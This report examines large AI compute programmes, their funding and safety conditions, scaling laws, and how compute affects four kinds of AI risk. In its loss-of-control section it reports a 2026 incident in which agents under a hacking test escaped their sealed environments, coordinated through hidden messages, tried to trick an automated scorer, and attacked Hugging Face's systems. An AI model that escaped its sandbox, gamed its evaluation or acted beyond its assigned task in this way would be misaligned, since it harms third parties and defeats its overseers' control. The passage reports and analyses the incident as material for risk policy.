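# Large AI compute programmes and safety risk

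## What is being built and which risks are at stake

An artificial intelligence (AI) data centre is a group of buildings full of specialised chips that companies use to develop and run AI models. The processing power of these chips is called compute. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies, joined by some governments, have invested heavily in compute, and by 2026 the spending was approaching a trillion dollars a year. A compute programme is a planned investment of this kind in chips, buildings and power supply, by a state, a company or both.

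AI risk researchers disagree about how these programmes affect the risk of serious harm. More compute lets developers train more capable models and run more copies of them, and a more capable model can do more damage if it goes wrong or is misused. But safety researchers also need compute for their experiments, and a site that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide from a regulator.

### What the chips do

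Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts buildings as one data centre if they are within about 10 km of each other, share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. Most of that hardware is graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Google and Amazon also design their own chips.

Training compute is for making a model. Over weeks or months, chips adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Research compute is for experiments, most of which never become a product. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or inside the company, where AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) write code and run tests.

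OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses its compute for much more than large training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and R&D, which includes both research and training. In 2024, R&D had the larger share, and most of that R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

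The same data centre can do all of this work, so a company can move chips from one job to another. A rule that limited only training would leave the company free to run thousands of agents on the same machines.

### How to count compute

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. To convert another chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides its peak speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speeds come from chip specifications, and real performance can differ. Chip companies don't consistently publish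 exact sales, and most of Epoch AI's estimates have a range of roughly a factor of two.

Companies tend to announce the size of their sites in gigawatts, a measure of how much electricity a site can draw. One gigawatt would power nearly a million homes, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025).

Capacity figures in watts may cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling and lighting. One campus in Abilene, Texas, comes to 824 megawatts by the first measure and 1.2 gigawatts by the second. Newer chips also do more computation per watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had about 0.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and about 0.9 million two years later. For a Texas site due in late 2028, the projection in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) works out at about 2.1 million per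 gigawatt. A cap on electricity would therefore have to keep falling to hold compute steady.

### How much there is

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Probably only 12 to 16 million were running then, because installation takes time. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, estimates that about 20.2 million were running by 31 March 2026, assuming chips enter use three months after sale.

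Spending has grown just as fast. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to calculations from their filings in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). That is about $920 billion a year. Their total for calendar 2026 should be lower, because spending rose during the year. Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) gives $330 billion for the first half and analysts' estimates of $469 billion for the second half and more than $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, but other companies are also building. Epoch AI puts total AI investment at an annual rate of close to $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output.

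Much of this compute is not used for the most advanced models. The five American frontier developers with the most compute (the companies or divisions that train the most capable AI) probably had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. The rest serves smaller model makers, work in fields such as biology and robotics, and the recommender systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed. Total data centre spending is therefore a poor measure of spending on frontier AI. The frontier developers' share may grow, though, since OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world's stock grew threefold.

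### Three programmes

Stargate is the best-known private programme. OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank plan to spend $500 billion on it. Epoch AI counts seven sites in the United States, with more than 9 gigawatts of capacity planned by 2029. That would power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the world had bought by the end of 2025.

Abilene is Stargate's flagship campus. The developer Crusoe builds it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In March 2025 Crusoe expected to finish all eight buildings by the middle of 2026 (Crusoe, 2025), but a year later it expected to finish by the end of 2026 (Crusoe, 2026). The first two buildings went up faster than any others that the energy research firm Cleanview had measured. However, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cites reports that power and cooling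 faults took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. Crusoe's decision to build a gas power plant on the site instead of relying on the grid alone raised the cost to $19.2 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, about twice the usual figure.

Outsiders do not know exactly when each building started operating. Cleanview listed the third and fourth as still offline in June 2026, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that they started in late May. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. Extrapolating from the pace of earlier buildings, Epoch AI expects the last two to be operating by 1 November. The site would then have about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, at a total cost of $31.2 billion.

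Public programmes are usually far smaller than private ones. The British government paid for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened in 2025 and serves researchers. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with about the computing power of one H100. The Abilene data centre has nearly 190 times as much compute.

In China's "East Data, West Computing" project, the central government plans where data centres should go and steers them towards the western provinces, while state telecoms operators and private cloud companies do much of the building. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports a national target of 300 exaFLOPS for 2025, or 300 billion billion operations per second. The target counts 32-bit operations, which are slower and more precise than the 8-bit operations used to calculate H100-equivalents, and it covers national computing capacity in general, so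 it is not directly comparable with the American figures.

### Four kinds of harm

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in a cyberattack or in work on a weapon, and the system does what its user wants. An accident is harm that nobody intends, caused by a system that fails without evading human control, as when a medical model recommends the wrong dose. Abuse of concentrated power means that the few people who control the most capable AI, in a company or a government, use it to escape the checks that others have on them, which can happen even if the AI works perfectly.

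A policy can reduce one risk while increasing another. Keeping the most powerful systems in a few well-guarded sites might make misuse harder, but it would also give more power to whoever runs those sites.

Loss of control used to be the most speculative risk on this list, but a small real example occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises named ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work in sealed environments, cut off from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

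OpenAI describes the agents' actions as unintended. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI told it where the attack had probably come from, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. Some news outlets have wrongly called the incident a joint experiment by the two companies.

The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at the safety organisation Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a general way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. On this account, they attacked Hugging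 Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

These numbers deserve some caution. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and there was so much text that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. But the two accounts agree on the main point, that hundreds of agents together did something nobody had asked for.

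The July attack was only partly a loss of control. The agents acted against their operators' intentions, but OpenAI could have stopped them if it had known that it needed to. On 27 June, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an earlier run of the same exercises, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to halt it. The July attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI detected it.

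OpenAI had enough compute to launch tens of thousands of agents for these tests, far more than its staff could watch individually. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so rules that apply only when a product reaches the public would not have covered it.

### A question that has an answer

Whether large compute programmes make AI more dangerous depends on what would happen without them. Campaigners for a worldwide slowdown compare a large build-out with a small one. A single company or a middle-sized country rarely has that choice, because the rest of the world keeps building regardless of what it decides.

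In early 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to enlarge the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900 megawatts, so OpenAI's withdrawal did not mean 900 megawatts less compute in the world. The delays at Abilene did not obviously slow the frontier either, because another company reached a gigawatt first. While Crusoe struggled with its power plant, Amazon finished a gigawatt of capacity in Indiana for OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to a March 2026 estimate by Cleanview.

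Speed also matters when comparing programmes, since a stock of chips that triples every year leaves less time to study each generation of models than one that doubles. So does the identity of the user, which may not be the company that built the site. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that its competitor xAI built for itself. Location determines which government can inspect a site and which laws bind its operator. The conditions on a programme matter too, because two programmes can buy identical chips while one must admit outside inspectors and set aside compute for safety research and the other answers only to its investors.

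The workable question is therefore whether a given programme, with its actual speed and users, makes each of the four harms more or less likely than the realistic alternative would. For a government considering a site, that alternative may be the same chips in another country under weaker rules, or the same chips at home two years later, and the answer can differ between the two.

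## What national AI strategies ask compute to do

Most governments that want more compute make it quicker or cheaper for companies to build, rather than building it themselves, and sometimes they buy or rent part of the result. Their reasons differ. American officials want to stay ahead of China, for instance, while Indian officials want start-ups to be able to afford chips. These reasons affect risk because a government that wants the world's most capable models will use its chips differently from one that wants to improve tax administration.

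### How a priority turns into capacity

For the largest American companies, money is often easier to find than a site with permits and power. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order to speed up federal approvals. The order covers data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, the energy projects that supply them, and chip factories, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The American Public Power Association reported that the administration also wants new categorical exclusions, which spare a whole class of projects from full environmental review. The Energy Department has looked for companies to build on its land, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

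Congress has since gone further with a bipartisan law, signed on 3 December 2026, that shortens the time for challenging a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction (AP, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*). Faster approvals and grid connections can save money as well as time, as Crusoe's expensive gas plant at Abilene suggests.

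The 2025 order also offers financial help, which Columbia Law School's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers* lists as loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements. With a guarantee, the government promises to repay the lender if the borrower can't, so the developer borrows at a lower rate. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy a project's output, such as electricity, for years ahead, which the developer can show to its bank. A state can get a lot built this way with little immediate spending, but taxpayers lose money if demand for AI falls short.

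A public supercomputer costs more up front, but the state decides who uses it. These machines are small by industry standards. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts the total power use of the US Energy Department's supercomputers at about 230 megawatts, less than a third of what Abilene's computing equipment will need.

Governments can also create demand for compute by becoming customers. Abu Dhabi's government, for example, sponsors a cloud service that the American company Oracle runs in the emirate. A cloud company with a large public contract can buy chips knowing that the government will pay to use them.

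Chip export rules affect how much computing capacity other countries can have. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China and requires licences for some other buyers, which gives it some influence over large computing sites abroad. It also promotes exports to countries it favours. TechRepublic's *White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump’s AI Action Initiatives* describes a July 2025 order that created an American AI Export Program for this purpose.

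In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to models themselves, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily switched the models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, an example of the kind of dependence governments had worried about for years.

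Many countries seek sovereign compute, meaning AI compute that a state can use and govern under its own law. Countries other than the United States and China usually get it through a deal with a foreign company. The host country offers land, power and often money, and the company supplies the hardware and the expertise to run it. This may not make the country much more independent, since the data centres still rely on American chips.

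### The American plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The strategy calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" (quoted in R&D World's *Trump's AI plan*). To achieve this, the administration proposes faster permits, a larger electricity grid, high-security data centres for the military and more training for electricians. The plan is not binding and sets no target for chips or gigawatts. Companies decide how much computing capacity to build and what to use it for.

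The Genesis Mission gives the government a more direct role. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, and put the Energy Department in charge of connecting the government's supercomputers, data and laboratories. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. FedScoop's *Trump order calls for integrated AI platform led by Energy secretary, OSTP* describes a shared platform on which researchers will train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate parts of their work.

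The source of the Genesis Mission's funding was unclear at first. CBS News' *Trump signs executive order launching "Genesis" mission to expedite scientific discovery* reported that the effort would begin with existing supercomputers at the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, and that officials might need more help from Congress. The department announced a first $320 million that December. By July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed contributions from more than 15 agencies, with the $5 billion covering research awards, datasets and facilities as well as computing. The defence department is one of the larger contributors, with more than $1.3 billion planned for the next fiscal year, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

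Companies have also made pledges. In July, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, including computing credits, access to models and some direct funding. On 8 October, the White House announced in a fact sheet that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion, but it is unclear whether this includes the earlier pledges. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* breaks the total down by company. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD pledged $1 billion and $500 million, well over half of the $2.4 billion. The frontier developers among the donors pledged much less: $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google.

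The 11 firms' contributions to the Genesis Mission are credits and tools rather than cash. The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* notes that the White House gave no delivery period and did not explain how it calculated the dollar values. The calculation matters because a company can value a credit at list price even if the computing costs it far less to provide.

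Even at face value, the pledge is roughly what Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spend on property and equipment in a day. Genesis therefore adds little to total American compute. What researchers do with it could matter more. The July list of projects includes automated laboratories, models that predict the behaviour of living systems, a system for detecting biological threats early, and AI agents that help design parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

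### Europe, Britain, China, India and Abu Dhabi

The European Commission's main proposal is a set of "gigafactories", very large computing centres that public and private investors would pay for together. Its *AI Continent Action Plan* of April 2025 proposed up to five, each with more than 100,000 advanced AI chips, and a fund of €20 billion. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe would build seven for about €30 billion, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That is roughly the cost of the single campus at Abilene.

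The European Commission wants European developers to train very large models in the gigafactories. Its existing "AI factories" are much smaller and mostly help companies and researchers use AI. One of them, 1HealthAI in north-western Spain, has a budget of $97.1 million for work on human, animal and environmental health.

In the *UK Compute Roadmap* of July 2025, the British government committed up to £2 billion to public computing. This includes a twentyfold expansion by 2030 of the AI Research Resource, the national pool of AI supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI. The government also expects the country to need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centre capacity by 2030, and companies would have to build nearly all of it. To attract them, it offers "AI Growth Zones", where developers get help with planning permission and grid connections.

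China's central government sets goals for AI use as well as computing capacity. Under the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, it wants AI devices and agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. Some local governments give smaller companies vouchers that pay part of their computing bills. The state also wants to depend less on American hardware, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips.

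The IndiaAI Mission, which India's cabinet approved in March 2024, has a budget of about $1.14 billion (Singh and Sengupta, 2025, *Sovereign AI*). The government signs up private suppliers to rent out chips and pays up to 40% of the bill for eligible users, such as start-ups, researchers and students, rather than buying all the chips itself. By 2025 the suppliers had offered about 38,000 chips. The subsidy gives suppliers a reason to install hardware that few Indian start-ups could afford to rent at full price. The government also backs models for Indian languages.

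Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), wants to have the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027. Its sovereign cloud has more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H100, and handles sensitive government data that must stay in the emirate. The technology group G42 is building a 5-gigawatt campus there. OpenAI and its partners plan to use 1 gigawatt of it under the name Stargate UAE. The campus needs American export licences for its chips.

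| Programme | Target | Who pays | Who may use the compute | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan and permitting order | Global dominance in AI; no numerical target for compute | Mostly companies, with federal loans, guarantees and tax incentives available | Whoever the owner chooses | No condition on models; security against foreign adversaries |
| US Genesis Mission | Double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade | More than 15 federal agencies, plus company pledges | National laboratories, federal agencies and selected research teams | No condition on models in the July announcement; federal security standards for the platform |
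| EU gigafactories | Seven sites for about €30 billion | Private investors, the EU and member states | European companies, researchers and public bodies | General duties under the EU's AI Act |
| UK Compute Roadmap | Twentyfold growth in the AI Research Resource by 2030; at least 6 gigawatts of capacity nationally | The state for research machines, companies for most data centres | Researchers and small firms on public machines; customers elsewhere | No model testing required for growth zones; a separately funded AI Security Institute |
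| China's AI Plus and East Data, West Computing | More than 90% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030; national capacity targets | State telecoms operators, private cloud companies and local governments | Companies and public bodies, some with vouchers | General rules for AI services offered to the public |
| IndiaAI Mission | Affordable chips and models for Indian languages | The central government, with users paying the rest of the hourly price | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | A separate safety programme with about 0.2% of the budget |
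| Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud and the G42 campus | An AI-native government by 2027; a 5-gigawatt campus | The emirate, G42 and foreign partners | Government and regulated industries on the cloud; OpenAI and others at the campus | Security and reporting terms in American chip licences |

### Where the disclosed money goes

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, tracks projects like these in its Sovereign AI Index. To be included, a project needs government backing, an explicit link to national strategic interests and substantial public investment in domestic compute, models or data. The index excludes the United States and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* had counted 184 projects by June 2026. Of these, 59% involved infrastructure, such as data centres or schemes that give people access to chips, 32% involved models and 9% involved data.

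Infrastructure is also the fastest-growing type of sovereign AI project. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024. In the first half of 2026, infrastructure projects made up 80% of sovereign AI projects, up from 62% in the previous six months, according to CNAS (2026).

The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the UAE and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the ten largest spenders, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. At Abilene's cost per unit, $300 million would pay for about 10,000 H100-equivalents and the buildings to house them. That much compute would be very useful to a university but is far below frontier scale.

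Much of this spending also goes abroad. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

The CNAS totals need careful reading because they combine money at very different stages, from a government's stated intention to cash already spent. A budget's label can also mislead. CNAS lists $3.54 billion for the Abu Dhabi cloud, or almost $900,000 for each of its roughly 4,000 chips. If one Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, the same amount of compute at Abilene would cost around $0.3 billion. The listed figure matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi set aside for its whole digital government strategy for 2025 to 2027, so most of it probably pays for software and services. Using it to estimate Abu Dhabi's compute would give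 a figure roughly ten times too high.

Disclosed public spending is therefore a reasonable guide to which governments care about sovereign AI, but a poor guide to how much compute they have. It would be even less useful in the United States, where private companies pay for nearly everything.

### Why the aim matters for risk

Only a few national strategies aim to build frontier AI. American officials state this goal openly, and the European gigafactories would at least make an attempt possible. Elsewhere, the aims are usually more modest. India mainly wants to provide chips to people who couldn't otherwise afford them. Abu Dhabi's government wants AI adoption and some independence from foreign control over its data. Most countries have several of these aims at once, and China has all of them.

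For most states, only the modest aims are realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by between two and three and a half each year, a pace only a handful of countries could match for long. They argue that a smaller state can still control inference by running models on domestic machines under domestic law.

South Korea's government wants the country to be one of the top three AI powers, and it supports A.X K1, a model that a group of companies led by SK Telecom trained from scratch. The group used at most 1,536 chips, each about as fast as an H100, for around 73 days. The Abilene data centre will have more than 600 times as much compute as those chips when it is finished.

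A frontier programme mostly affects the risk of loss of control. It creates systems with abilities nobody has studied yet, and if those systems can evade their operators, people may find out only after training them. It may also push rival companies and governments to move faster. American officials hope their lead will make the country safer, and it could, depending on how they use it.

A programme for access or adoption mostly spreads abilities that already exist. Accidents become more likely as more hospitals and government offices rely on AI, because it can fail in more places. These failures are usually easier to study and correct, because people have used similar models elsewhere. Access can also reduce risk, for example when safety researchers use public machines to run large experiments they couldn't run otherwise.

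A country that runs its own models is harder to blackmail, and that has been a serious consideration since June 2026. But many sovereign projects build on open-weight models, which anyone can download. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability in one, its developer cannot withdraw the model or block a particular user, so the government running the model has to provide whatever safeguards it needs.

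Those safeguards matter more as open models improve. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and published the results in July 2026. On a simulated company network, the model completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, and its built-in safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten, but the evaluators had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

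This is a weak argument against sovereign compute in particular, because a criminal who wants to run Kimi K3 can rent chips from a commercial cloud. The stronger worry is that a government with its own chips and models can use them for hacking or surveillance without any foreign company being able to refuse.

A programme's size isn't always a good guide to its risk. A biology model for the Genesis Mission could use a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a commercial chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen. A government that checks only its largest training runs would miss such a model.

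A data centre's purpose can also change after it is built. The owner of one built for hospitals and small businesses can later rent it to a frontier developer, unless the terms of public support forbid it.

### What governments ask for in return

Governments attach many conditions to their help, but few concern whether the AI is safe. Under the December 2026 law, new American data centres must have a plan to pay for the extra electricity demand or build their own power supply. According to a summary by the law firm Mitchell Williams, the Action Plan calls for American products throughout the domestic computing stack and supporting infrastructure free of technology from foreign adversaries. China reportedly has a similar rule for state-funded data centres, favouring Chinese technology over foreign technology.

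American export licences also carry conditions. When the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in November 2025, it required the company to meet security and reporting standards. These can reduce misuse by making it harder to divert the chips or steal a model, but they don't require anyone to test what the models do.

Governments can set conditions on how models behave when they want to. On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump told federal agencies not to buy AI models that the administration considers politically left-leaning. A government could use the same kind of purchasing rule to exclude models that fail a safety test.

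The United States briefly had a condition closer to that. In January 2025 President Joe Biden signed an order that offered federal sites for AI data centres and required developers to evaluate the national-security implications of the models they built there. Trump revoked it in the July permitting order. When his administration announced a voluntary agreement with the industry, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the administration prefers to work with companies rather than regulate them.

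Trump's Action Plan contains one real safety condition, on biology. It recommends requiring institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This would make it harder for someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus to get the material to make it. Another provision is roughly the opposite of a safety condition, since it discourages sending federal AI money to states with "burdensome" AI regulations.

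Elsewhere, safety tends to have its own budget. Britain funds the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, but a company doesn't have to submit its models to the institute to get help in a growth zone. India's mission allocates 20.46 crore rupees (about $2 million) of its 10,372 crore budget to a programme called Safe and Trusted AI, and 44% to compute. A separate budget can pay for good research, but it gives the researchers no power over the people using the chips.

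The European Union instead relies on a general law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models offered in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, whoever paid for the compute. The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than ten trillion trillion operations. China's rules also apply regardless of funding, and companies offering generative AI to the public may need to pass a security assessment and register their models.

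A general law has a big advantage over a condition on subsidies, because a company can avoid the condition by turning down the money. The companies behind Stargate could easily do without a grant. But laws of this kind mostly apply when a company releases a model, so they may not cover an unreleased prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly complain that regulators concentrate on the terms of a model's release and pay too little attention to how people run it.

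Permits may give governments more leverage than money does. Every large data centre needs approval and usually a grid connection. A legislature can speed up approvals and add a requirement in the same bill, as the new American law does. Such a requirement could in principle make operators admit outside inspectors, or keep AI agents off the open internet during hacking tests.

This has practical problems. Officials who review power lines know little about AI models, and a strict condition in one country might send the project to another. It is also unclear which company the condition should bind. At Abilene, Crusoe needed the permission to build, but it neither owns the chips nor makes the models.

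## How more compute speeds up AI progress

Governments and companies buy chips because they expect better AI, but how much AI improves depends on how they use the chips.

### From chips to capability

A developer can turn extra compute into capability by training larger models, running more experiments, or running finished models in more copies or for longer.

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text and code. With more compute, developers can train a model with more weights, train it on more text, or both. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to a high score.

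Compute used for experiments speeds up AI progress indirectly. Researchers usually test an idea on small models before larger ones, because some ideas stop working as models get larger. With more chips, they can test more ideas at once, and on models closer to full size.

Running finished models also takes compute. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, do better on hard problems partly because they use more compute. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI capability and found that three began to rise faster around the time these models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools, did not. Developers also started using much more reinforcement learning in the same months, so the comparison can't show how much of the change came from longer reasoning.

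Extra copies of a model matter most if they can do research. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, the researcher Tom Davidson gave a toy calculation in which the chips that trained a model could run it for 40 million steps a second, with each step producing roughly one token. Even if it took a thousand steps to match one second of a researcher's thinking, that would equal 40,000 researchers working around the clock. The leading companies had hundreds of researchers at the time.

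All these uses compete for the same chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs in early 2025. A training run that continued the growth of earlier GPT models would have taken up about half of them for three months, and customers were already using perhaps 44% of the company's compute. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A company's stock of chips can therefore grow for years without its training runs getting bigger.

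### What ten times the compute buys

The standard measure of pretraining is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

In a well-balanced training run, loss follows a power law:

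L = E + k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the loss that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate k and α from data. Ten times the compute multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−α), whatever the starting point. Reducing it by the same proportion again requires another tenfold increase in compute.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put α at about 0.05 and assumed no floor, so ten times the compute would cut the loss by 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a different balance of model size and training text, and estimated a floor. Their results imply an α of about 0.15, so ten times the compute would remove 30% of the loss above the floor. For their own 70-billion-weight model, that would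 lower the total loss by only about 4%.

This curve is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes over many orders of magnitude. A company can therefore fit it to small training runs and predict the loss of a large one, as the online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains.

A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began solving major open problems in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

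Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. This complicates safety work because a developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well without knowing whether the model will be able to break into a hospital's network.

### Hardware and better algorithms

Compute grows because companies spend more and chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that the largest cloud companies raise their spending by about 70% a year, while AI chips deliver about 30% more performance per dollar each year.

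Better algorithms multiply the effect of more compute. A training method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Davidson cited estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and that better pretraining algorithms were adding a factor of about 2.5. Together these gave a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, which is the compute the old methods would have needed for the same result.

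Improvements after pretraining add to this. According to Davidson, a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or the tools a model can use often raised performance in one area more than training with five times as much compute would have. Researchers can often find these improvements without large experiments.

Loss doesn't capture most of that progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling paper, released Anthropic's loss record in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives some of the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored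 137, below o3.

Pretraining may account for roughly half of recent progress outside the leading companies. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models with similar loss and finds that their capability rose about 52% as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov cautions that the figure may not apply to closed models.

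Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. According to Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 to continue the old trend. Some of the strongest models in the world were therefore trained with much less compute than the largest possible runs would use.

Chips still matter, because researchers need them to find better algorithms and reinforcement learning also takes compute. Any estimate that divides progress between hardware and algorithms counts some progress that chips made possible as algorithmic.

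### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss record, which covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take five to six months. A power law with steadily growing compute would instead predict a gradual slowdown.

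Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from research and how much from compute.

There is a fairly mundane explanation, which the commenter gw (2026) sets out in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it got past the problem, and two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute then took effect together. (Such jumps have risks of their own, which a later section covers.)

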